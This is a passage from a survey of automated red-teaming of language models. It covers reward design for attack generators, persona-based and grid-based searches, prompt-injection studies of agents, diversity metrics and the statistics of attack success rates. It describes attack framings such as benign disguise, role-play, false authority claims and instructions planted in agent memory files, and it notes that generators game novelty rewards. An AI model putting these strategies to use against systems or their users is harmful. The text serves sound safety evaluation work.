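Rainbow Teaming improves the tasks but leaves the model that writes them unchanged. Reinforcement learning trains that model by rewarding it when a task succeeds. With success as the only reward, the generator soon finds a few tasks that work and repeats them, because a new success earns no more than an old one. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a bonus for novelty. In simplified form, the reward for a task *x* that draws a reply *y* is

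*R*(*y*) + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*B*<sub>words</sub>(*x*) + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*B*<sub>meaning</sub>(*x*)

*R* measures how harmful the reply is. *B*<sub>words</sub> falls when the task shares more word sequences with earlier tasks, *B*<sub>meaning</sub> falls when its meaning is closer to theirs, and the two *λ*s set how much novelty counts. The full formula has further terms that keep the text natural and somewhat random.

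In tests on small models, the bonus made the tasks more varied without making them less effective. Rewarding variety in the target's replies instead produced less varied tasks, perhaps because the generator could get different replies from kinds of question it had already tried.

A generator can earn the novelty bonus by rewording the same few strategies, as *PIPETTE* (2026) reports for several methods that use such a bonus. GFlowNets, a family of methods that includes *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), instead train a generator to write each task with a probability proportional to its reward. A task with a reward of 0.9 should then appear three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3, whereas plain reinforcement learning would tend to drop the lower-reward task altogether.

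Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combined trained generators with an archive. Their grid has 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and four generators share the styles among them. At each step a generator receives a harm *c* and a style *s*, writes a task for that cell, and earns

*r*(*c*, *s*, *x*) = E[*p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) · *p*(*s* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*)]

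Here *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is a judge model's estimate of the probability that the exchange involves harm *c*, and *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the task has style *s*. The factor *r*(*x*, *y*) is the judge's rating of how unsafe the reply is, and E averages over the target's possible replies. Because the factors multiply, even a very effective task scores near zero if it falls in the wrong cell.

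Wang and colleagues compared this design, QDRT, with Rainbow Teaming and with Ruby Teaming, a variant that also keeps a record of past successes. They also compared it with two methods that train the generator, a GFlowNet and REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning with no reward for variety. The table gives QD-scores, with coverage in brackets. The fourth row shows a generator trained only on examples labelled with their cells, before any reinforcement learning.

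| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| Labelled examples only | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
| GFlowNet | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

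The paper's headline gains, 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage, equal QDRT's average relative gains over the GFlowNet on these three targets. Coverage rose by 21 percentage points, from about 76% to 97%. The GFlowNet was the strongest baseline on QD-score, but the generator trained only on labelled examples had slightly higher coverage on all three targets. Specifying which cell a generator should aim for evidently accounts for a good part of the breadth, even without a reward.

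The comparison favours QDRT because its generators were trained to fill the same grid that the researchers used for scoring, while REINFORCE and the GFlowNet were not. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles to check whether the result depended on the labelling model, and QDRT still led the GFlowNet by 25% to 34%. But they did not redo the ratings of unsafe replies, which came from the same classifier that had supplied the reward, so the check can't show whether the generators had learned to exploit that classifier's errors.

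Rainbow Teaming's coverage of 40% to 66% is surprisingly low for a method designed to fill a grid. Samvelyan and colleagues choose a cell before generating the task and file the task there without a classifier, whereas Wang and colleagues label tasks after generation. Some of the difference between the two papers may therefore come from tasks that did not fit the cells they were written for, although the papers also used different targets and starting prompts.

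A grid also can't measure coverage of anything it has no row or column for. None of the 11 styles is decomposition, and the generators' instructions called for one-line questions, so even 98% coverage is no evidence about goals that an attacker spreads over several messages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles would change the scores.

Such a grid also fixes the goals. Padmakumar and colleagues instead trained a generator to accept any goal that a tester describes in words. The version that performed best during training raised the success rate from 33.89% to 85% on goals it had practised and from 20.87% to 29.35% on new ones. Different judges produced the two pairs of figures, but the gain on new goals is clearly modest. This suggests that the generator learned much more about particular goals than about red teaming in general. Adding a reward for variety helped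 in some runs and made others collapse.

### Giving the tester a persona

A list of harms and styles doesn't specify who is asking. In *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes each task from the point of view of an invented person, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. The persona belongs to the tester, not the target, so if the museum's generator writes a task as a teacher planning a school trip, the task will often be a benign-context disguise rather than role-play.

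The program can use a fixed persona or generate one to suit each starting prompt. When it generates one, a model scores how well the new persona and the current one fit the prompt, and the program keeps the higher-scoring one.

Deng and colleagues added personas to RainbowPlus and tested the result on GPT-4o. RainbowPlus alone succeeded on 11% of attempts, and the versions with personas on 13% to 28%. The largest reported relative gain was 144.1%.

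Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on six models in *PersonaTeaming* and found smaller gains. RainbowPlus without a persona averaged 15.3%. The better of two hand-written expert personas raised this to 25.7%, a relative gain of 68%, while two hand-written ordinary-user personas lowered it slightly, to 14.3% and 13.3%.

Expert personas that the program invented as it ran succeeded 22.3% of the time and produced more varied wording than the baseline. Ordinary-user personas invented the same way produced the most varied wording but succeeded only 16.0% of the time. The hand-written personas included only two experts and two ordinary users, so the difference between those groups may be partly due to which four personas were chosen.

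The 2026 study also gave the tool to 11 people who evaluate generative AI for a living. The prompts it wrote from their own personas surprised all of them. They held back more when they wrote as "I" than when they wrote about somebody else, and one said the first person "felt too close". This matters for human red teams too, because a tester's discomfort can leave a gap in a task set, and that gap can look like a finding about the model.

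Invented users reflect a language model's idea of people, and Deng and colleagues concede that their personas fall far short of people's real experience and can be stereotypical. A task set with a hundred personas could therefore miss questions that a real teacher would ask the museum.

### Searching without a preset grid

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, dropped the list of categories. Their program breeds new prompts from successful ones and sorts them into "species" by similarity, so that one successful family doesn't take over the search. The chosen similarity measure, instead of the grid, then determines which prompts count as different.

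They compared two measures of how close two prompts are. The first represents each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers and takes the distance between the lists. The second has a model judge whether the two prompts imply each other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming species: grouping prompts around the most successful member, or linking any prompts that are close enough, so that a species can grow as a chain.

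Chains can join prompts that have little in common. A question about the exhibition's date may resemble one about the ticket price, which may resemble one about refunds, so questions about dates and refunds end up in the same species. In a trial on 3,139 prompts, chains based on distance put only 1.7% of members in a species with the wrong topic. Chains based on implication misplaced 80.6%, and one species held 96% of the prompts that belonged to any species.

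In the search itself, each set-up had ten runs of 2,000 prompts. The implication chains typically ended with two species and the distance chains with 55, but both had a median score of 0.80 for their 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without species. The number of species was therefore a poor guide to how harmful the best prompts were. It was also a poor guide to their variety, because they grew more alike in every set-up. Results varied too much between runs to establish which way of forming species works better.

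The two searches differed in what they found, though a red team that looked only at the top scores would have rated them as equal. Among the highest-scoring results, the distance chains had 21 species covering 20 topics, while the implication chains had 70 prompts outside any species, covering only seven topics. Of those prompts, 34 traced back to a single starting prompt.

Searching without a grid may turn up a kind of task that nobody thought to list, but it leaves no empty cells to show what the search missed. The museum could avoid this problem by searching freely and then sorting the results into its 20 cells.

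### From testing to training

Developers can also use generated tasks to train the models they test. WildTeaming introduces WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompt-response pairs. Its prompts include plain harmful requests, plain harmless ones, and versions of both rewritten to look like jailbreaks. The paper trains versions of a small Llama model on different parts of the set and tests them on new prompts from the same generator.

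| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests in jailbreak form that succeeded | Harmless requests in jailbreak form that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only, plain and jailbreak | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |

Training on harmful requests alone gave the best result in the middle column but left the model of little use to anyone whose honest request looked like a jailbreak. The model learned little about framing from plain examples alone. The results also depend on the source of the test. On the older "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which did not come from WildTeaming, 14.0% of attempts succeeded against the model trained on all four kinds, far below the 66.0% for a model without the safety examples but well above 1.7%.

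Samvelyan and colleagues found the same limit. They trained a small Llama model to refuse 1,200 prompts from Rainbow Teaming archives, and the success rate of 300 other prompts from the same archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. The new search could adapt to the model's new defences, which the 300 prompts predated. A developer who trains on generated tasks therefore needs to run a new search afterwards, preferably with a different generator, to find out how much safer the model has become.

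In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) improved a generator and a target in turn over three rounds, using conversations of up to five turns that could include role-play and decomposition. Each round used 600 harmful goals, plus 1,000 harmless prompts to preserve the model's general abilities. The generator's average success rate against six models rose from 58% after the first round to 64% after the third. The target did better on safety tests and, according to Guo and colleagues, did not refuse more harmless requests than before.

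Training both sides together may also change how varied the attacks are. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites one earlier study in which the attacks were diverse and another in which they became less varied during training.

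## Whether a generated set is really diverse

Studies can reach different conclusions about whether training makes a generator's tasks less varied, partly because they measure variety differently. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have not agreed on a single measure. Most researchers compare the tasks' wording, compare their meanings, or sort the tasks into labelled categories and count the categories. The same set of tasks can look varied by one measure and repetitive by another.

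### Wording, meaning and labels

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, adapted it from BLEU, a score designed for judging machine translation. BLEU compares a text with one or more reference texts and gives a number from 0 to 1, which rises with the share of the text's word sequences that also occur in the references. Self-BLEU compares each task *s* in a set *S* with all the others and takes the average:

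Self-BLEU(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> BLEU(*s*, *S* without *s*)

A lower score means more variety. Two tasks count as different if they share few word sequences, even if they ask for the same thing in the same way.

A Self-BLEU score depends on the length of the word sequences it compares. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, texts from one simple model scored 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with sequences of up to five. Two other models changed places in the ranking depending on the length, so scores from studies with different settings aren't comparable. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that Self-BLEU can be poor at detecting mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few outputs. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that it is also slow on large sets, because the amount of computation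 grows with the square of the number of texts.

To compare meanings, researchers measure the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. For *n* tasks with embeddings *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, the mean pairwise distance is

*d̄* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> [1 − cos(*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, *e*<sub>*j*</sub>)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical tasks have a distance of 0. Many paraphrases that Self-BLEU would count as different are close together by this measure. But a question about the museum's discount code may be far from one about its opening date because the subjects differ, even if both rely on the same pretext. Wang and colleagues warn that a large distance between two prompts doesn't make them different kinds of attack.

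Coverage uses labels instead. For a grid *G* of goals and framings,

coverage(*S*) = (number of cells in *G* that contain at least one task from *S*) / |*G*|

Two tasks count as different only if they belong in different cells, so a hundred wordings of one idea count once. Some studies count a cell only if a task in it has succeeded, so their coverage measures the target's weaknesses as well as the generator's breadth.

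### Two sets for the museum

Suppose one generator writes 100 tasks that paraphrase a few ideas. Each asks for the opening date or the ticket price, plainly, inside a story, or with a claim to be a journalist. These tasks fill six of the 20 cells in the museum's grid, a coverage of 0.30. Another generator writes only 40 tasks, but they fill 15 cells, a coverage of 0.75.

Self-BLEU could rank the two sets in the opposite order. "When does the next exhibition open?" and "What date will the new show begin?" have no two-word sequence in common, although both are plain requests for the opening date. "I write for a local paper. What is the opening date?" shares eight of its ten two-word sequences with the same text with "discount code" in place of "opening date", although the goals differ. If the 100 tasks are mostly like the first pair and the 40 tasks mostly like the second, the set that fills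 six cells will look more varied by Self-BLEU.

The size of a set also affects both measures. Self-BLEU tends to make larger sets look more repetitive, because each of the 100 tasks has 99 others with which it might share a phrase, while each of the 40 has only 39. Coverage favors larger sets, because every extra task is another chance to fill a cell. A fair comparison would draw the same number of tasks from each set.

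Coverage also ignores how the tasks are distributed among the cells. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for AI agents, uses two measures of evenness to check whether a few categories dominate its findings. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of tasks in cell *k* and *K* is the number of cells, they are

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub>²

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub> / ln *K*

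The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two tasks drawn at random come from different cells, and the most crowded cells affect it most. The entropy is 0 if all the tasks are in one cell and 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole grid, so it also falls when a set uses only part of the grid. The table shows both measures for the museum's sets and for an extra version of the smaller set that has 26 tasks in one cell and one in each of the other 14.

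| | 100 tasks, even over 6 cells | 40 tasks, even over 15 cells | 40 tasks, 26 of them in one of 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The lopsided set has the same coverage as the even one, but it scores below the 100 paraphrases on both evenness measures. A red team that saw only the coverage figure would not know that 14 of its results each depended on a single task.

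### Rewarding only success

In one experiment in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning that rewarded only success produced attacks that succeeded 96% of the time but scored 0.05 for variety of style. The method with the most varied styles scored 0.48 and succeeded 79% of the time.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the loss of variety during training. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, wrote attacks on Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model, and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The models took turns training for 12 rounds, with 24 updates in total for the attacker and 12 for the defender. Tava ran the procedure three times.

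After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals that were not in its training set. Tava calculated the mean pairwise embedding distance *d*<sub>*b*</sub> between the attacks on each goal *b*, and compared the total after *u* updates with the total for the untrained attacker:

attack diversity retention = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *d*<sub>*b*</sub>(*u*) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *d*<sub>*b*</sub>(0)

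A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Comparing attacks only within a goal keeps differences in subject from being counted as differences in approach. The measure is relative to the starting spread, so an attacker that was repetitive from the start could still score 1.

In tests after the last round, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained defender rose from 4% to 85% in one run and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others. In two runs the attacks became more varied before they became less varied, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66, so an early check would have been misleading.

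Part of the loss may be due to the attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, with retention of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. But length is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the run in which the attacks grew least, by 16%, had the lowest retention by both measures.

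Runs with the same retention could still rely on different strategies. Tava's software sorted the successful training attacks into seven families. Two runs ended with a retention of 0.63, but by the last update hypothetical framing, which includes fiction, accounted for 79% of successes in one and 32% in the other. In the second run, three other families had at least 17% each. The labels are rough because the software chose the family whose description was closest in embedding space, and nobody checked its choices. Still, they suggest that retention doesn't always show whether an attacker depends on one approach or several. Attacks that used a persona never exceeded 9.3% of successes, and false claims of authority never exceeded 2.8%, so training a defender on these attacks would have given it few examples of either.

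The experiment used only 26 goals, one of which Tava had to leave out of the measure. All three runs used the same goals, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples would be. Both models are small by current standards, and the attacks were single prompts. Tava also stopped training after seeing that retention had fallen below the 0.75 threshold, which can make the final results look more certain than they are. No run used a different reward, so the experiment can't show that rewarding only success caused the loss.

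### New wording for the same strategy

*PIPETTE* reported in November 2026 that rewarding variety as well as success may only produce new wordings of the same few strategies. The study concerns instructions planted in material that an agent reads (prompt injection), so its detailed results may not apply to requests that users type themselves.

The study examined two earlier methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks for low word overlap or for distance in embedding space. They found that the generator could earn these rewards without changing its strategy, by altering capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith encourages randomness in the generator's choice of words, but does so less once attacks begin to work.

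To compare strategies rather than wording, the PIPETTE team had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies. Another model then rated how fully the dictionary explained attacks from a separate source, and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a generator keeps finding useful new strategies, these ratings should rise during training.

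RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 with one target model and 0.35 with another, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after an early stage. PIPETTE's own generator, which earned a bonus for successful attacks that its current dictionary explained poorly, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The score is an imperfect count of strategies, because it can fall even though a growing collection of attacks cannot lose strategies. A fall must therefore partly reflect how the dictionary summarises the collection. The researchers suggest that frequently repeated strategies may crowd out the rest.

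This kind of collapse matters most when developers train a model on the attacks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of its training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each method's attacks, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The strongest of these succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

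The study made the same comparison in three other set-ups. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in two and the better result in one, but each difference was only one or two tasks. The evidence is enough to show that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a more robust model, but not that larger collections usually produce less robust models.

### Using one taxonomy to write and score tasks

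A diversity score based on labels from a fixed taxonomy is harder to inflate by rewording tasks, but it becomes circular if the generator works from the same taxonomy, as Wang and colleagues' generator did.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) measured how diverse successful attacks were. Its program, AutoPI, attacks agents through planted instructions. It works through a taxonomy of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques, and reworks attacks that fail. A technique counts as covered if at least one attack using it succeeds. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI covered 31 techniques, and PIMiner, the best of three rival programs, covered 22. Another rival, CtH, covered 21, although it broke about twice as many test scenarios as AutoPI. More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks contained a claim of authority.

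Damianakis and Psounis had a different model label the technique in each successful attack. They gave it only the attack's text, not the intended technique or the name of the program that wrote the attack. Of 132 labelled successes from the sweep through the taxonomy, 73% showed the intended sub-technique. Counting intended techniques would therefore have credited AutoPI with some that its attacks did not contain.

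With 98 successes from each program, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller gap than the one between their final totals of 31 and 22. PIMiner had nearly reached its final total by that point, while AutoPI kept adding techniques as its successes accumulated.

The researchers also measured diversity by embedding distance, which needs no taxonomy. They replaced each attack's goal with a placeholder so that differences in subject would not count. The mean distance was 0.47 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner with one embedding model, but PIMiner scored higher with another, at 0.53 compared with at most 0.50 for AutoPI. AutoPI scored higher with both models on the scenarios that a standard ready-made attack had failed to break.

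On a smaller benchmark, with eight successes from each program, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner combined about five techniques in each attack, while AutoPI used fewer than two. With so few successes, a generator can raise its coverage by packing many techniques into one text, but this makes it harder to tell which technique worked.

Together, the checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's breadth is just a product of the labelling, though its lead over PIMiner is less clear than it appears from the headline figures. The results still depend on the taxonomy, because the labelling model had to use the same categories as the generator. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different values. Coverage also depends heavily on the level of detail. PIMiner's successes cover all six of the taxonomy's broad classes, but only 65% of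 its techniques and 36% of its sub-techniques.

### A coverage curve

Coverage usually rises quickly at first and then slows, as more of the new tasks fall into cells that already have one. A plot of coverage against the number of tasks generated is more informative than a final percentage, because it shows whether generating more tasks still increases coverage.

Li, Hu and colleagues published such a curve in *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026). They tested assistants that keep lasting files of instructions, memories and skills, which an attacker can corrupt. Nine kinds of harm and twelve attack strategies give 108 possible pairs. According to the researchers, an unguided generator tends to return to a few familiar pairs. Their program therefore counts the cases collected for each pair and instructs the generator to favour neglected pairs and avoid settings and phrasings that keep recurring.

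Within the first 500 successful cases, the program had covered every kind of harm and every strategy. Twelve well-chosen cases could do the same while covering only 11% of the possible pairs of harm and strategy, so the number of pairs covered is more informative. The program covered more than 95 pairs (88%) in tests where the assistant's files already contained malicious instructions, and more than 65 (60%) in tests where the attack first had to get instructions into those files. Pair coverage was still rising after 500 cases.

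The lower figure is hard to interpret because the program kept a case only if the attack had worked on a trial agent. An empty cell could mean that the generator wrote nothing for that pair, that the agent resisted every attempt, or that the pair made no sense. Only resistance would count in the agent's favor. Evaluators can distinguish it from a lack of attempts by reporting how many cells they tried as well as how many had a success.

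The program also chooses the harm and the strategy before it writes a case. If its coverage counts are based on those choices, the counts have the same weakness that AutoPI's independent labels exposed.

### Framings outside the grid

If the labels are accurate, high coverage means that the red team tried at least one task of nearly every listed kind. If only successful tasks count, it means that at least one task of nearly every kind succeeded. The red team still may not have found the most effective task of each kind.

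Coverage also can't reveal framings missing from the list. Suppose the museum notices that some visitors ask for the date in another language, and adds this to the grid as a fifth framing. The grid now has 25 cells, and the 40-task set's coverage falls from 0.75 to 0.60, although neither the tasks nor the assistant has changed.

Estimating the risk of unlisted failures requires a different kind of sample, drawn at random from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure its testers have not yet seen. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which in its simplest form divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the museum read 200 randomly chosen visitor conversations and found six kinds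 of failure that each occurred once, the estimate would be 6/200, or 3%.

The new method gives an upper limit on this probability, and the limit remains valid even if testers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as they are satisfied. In an experiment with records of real coding-agent sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%.

Both the simple estimate and the new method depend on how the sample relates to actual use. Testers may choose some tasks more often than users would, but they must know by how much, and every kind of task that occurs in use must have some chance of appearing in the test. A generator restricted to a fixed grid can't produce framings outside the grid, so testers can't put a limit on the risk from those framings, however many tasks it writes or however they weight the results.

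## What success rates on generated tasks show

Most red-team studies summarize their results as an attack success rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this is usually the share of goals the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. Suppose the museum's red team makes ten attempts at each of its five goals and succeeds once with each. It could report a success rate of 100% by counting goals or 10% by counting attempts.

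### What a rate estimates

A success rate describes the tasks that a team ran, but readers usually take it as evidence of something wider, such as how safe the assistant is. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it like the survival rate in a medical trial, which doctors use to estimate survival among patients outside the trial. A red team would similarly use its success rate to estimate the probability *α* that an attack achieves its goal. The meaning of *α* depends on the whole threat model, including the definition of success and the number of tries, so changing any part of the threat model can change *α* even if the target stays the same.

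Comparing two success rates makes sense if they measure comparable things and each is accurate. Two-year survival on a new drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same Llama 2 model. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. If every response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time.

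Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem, because test writers rarely check that the requests are equally difficult. A model may do worse on hate speech than on crime only because the hate-speech requests were harder. The comparison is sounder when both sets of requests come from real traffic, because the rates then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

### Repeated tries

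If every try at a goal has the same probability *p* of success, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in *K* = 50 tries is about 64%. A team that allows 50 tries can therefore report a 64% success rate on the same target for which a team that allows one try reports 2%.

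The formula applies to a single goal. A published rate averages over many goals, some much harder than others, so a single-try rate doesn't determine the rate for 50 tries.

| How an average single-try rate of 2% comes about | Goals achieved within 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 64% |
| Half the goals have a 4% chance and the rest have none | 44% |
| 2% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do | 2% |

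Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in data from repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because a few prompts rarely worked. Llama 3 8B did not show this slowdown, because every prompt eventually worked on it.

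Which of two attack methods succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with a single try was ahead when both had 15. The researchers also used 100 tries per goal to estimate how the chance of success varied between goals, and from that predicted the success rate for 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The estimates apply only to the attack, target, judge and set of goals that produced them.

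A jailbreak that gets 50 tries ought to do better than 50 tries at the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues measured this baseline by sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model. The judge counted at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, the best reached 88% on this model, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable, though the researchers expected the judges to agree on most responses. They also set the model to choose its words much more randomly than usual, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. The experiment is stronger evidence against the usual practice of comparing jailbreaks with a single plain attempt than evidence that the jailbreaks were useless.

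In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 50 plain requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored the responses with three judging methods. They used a more ordinary level of randomness, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. With one response per request, none of the methods found a success. With 100 responses per request, the methods counted successes on 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, by informal and subjective criteria. Repeating the requests therefore raised the success rate, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge. The researchers hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

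In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack method led a second by 64% to 32%. After they changed both the number of tries and the way the first method searched, it trailed by 16% to 66%. Because they made both changes at once, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tries. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries and giving the plain request as many tries as the attack.

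### The mix of framings

A generated set usually contains several framings, and its overall success rate is a weighted average. If *w*<sub>*f*</sub> is the share of tasks with framing *f*, and *r*<sub>*f*</sub> is the success rate of those tasks, then

overall rate = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *w*<sub>*f*</sub> *r*<sub>*f*</sub>

Suppose role-play succeeds 2% of the time against the museum's assistant and benign disguise succeeds 20% of the time. A task set split evenly between the two gives an overall success rate of 11%. A set with 10% role-play and 90% benign disguise gives 18.2%, though the assistant and the rules are the same.

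The mix can even make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose the museum updates the assistant, and the rates fall to 1% for role-play and 15% for disguise. If the old version was tested on the even mix and the new one is tested on the 10/90 mix, the reported rate rises from 11% to 13.6%, although the new version is safer against both framings. This can easily happen with a generator that learns from its successes, because it will write more of whatever worked last time. The museum could avoid the problem by reporting each framing separately or by keeping the weights fixed. Those weights should come from the threat model and need not be even.

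Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much the choice of framing matters. They ran one automated attack on two small open models, using 100 harmful prompts and three framings, with up to three rounds of rewriting for each framing.

| Target | Average of the three framings | Best single framing | Prompts that at least one framing broke |
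|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67% | 75% | 93% |

All three columns are valid success rates, but for different attackers: one who picks a framing at random, one who already knows the best framing, and one who tries all three. Some of the rise in the last column must come from extra tries, since using all three framings allows three times as many. Running a single framing for nine rounds would have shown how much of the rise comes from those tries.

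Maple and colleagues want researchers to publish the last column alongside a measure of how unusual the best result is:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

For Mistral-7B, the mean success rate over all nine combinations of framing and number of rounds was 39.7%, and the best was 69%. The gap as a fraction of the best result is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or about 0.42. A value near 0 would mean that the best result was typical. Both measures depend on which variants the researchers chose to test, so leaving out weak variants makes the best result look more typical than it is.

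### Errors by the judge

An automatic judge makes two kinds of error: it misses some real successes and counts some failures as successes. If TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the expected success rate with one try per goal is

expected rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

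Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, both with a true attack success probability of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the balance of false positives and false negatives differs. For the first system, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, so the expected measured success rate is 0.60. For the second, the judge's rates are 0.76 and 0.16, so the expected measured success rate is 0.46. Anyone comparing the two measured success rates would wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

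If a team knows both error rates for each system, it can undo the distortion:

*α* = (expected rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. To learn the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each target and each attack method, including responses the judge counted as failures. Few studies do this. One overall accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough, as the example shows.

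False positives matter most for well-defended targets. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The expected reported success rate is then 5.85%, and about 85% of the reported successes are false positives. But a low rate also leaves fewer reported successes to check. When Franco tried fixed transformations on Claude Fable 5, the judges found only 17 successes, so a person could read them all.

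The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the attack success rate, as scored by a rule-based judge, was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks instead, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

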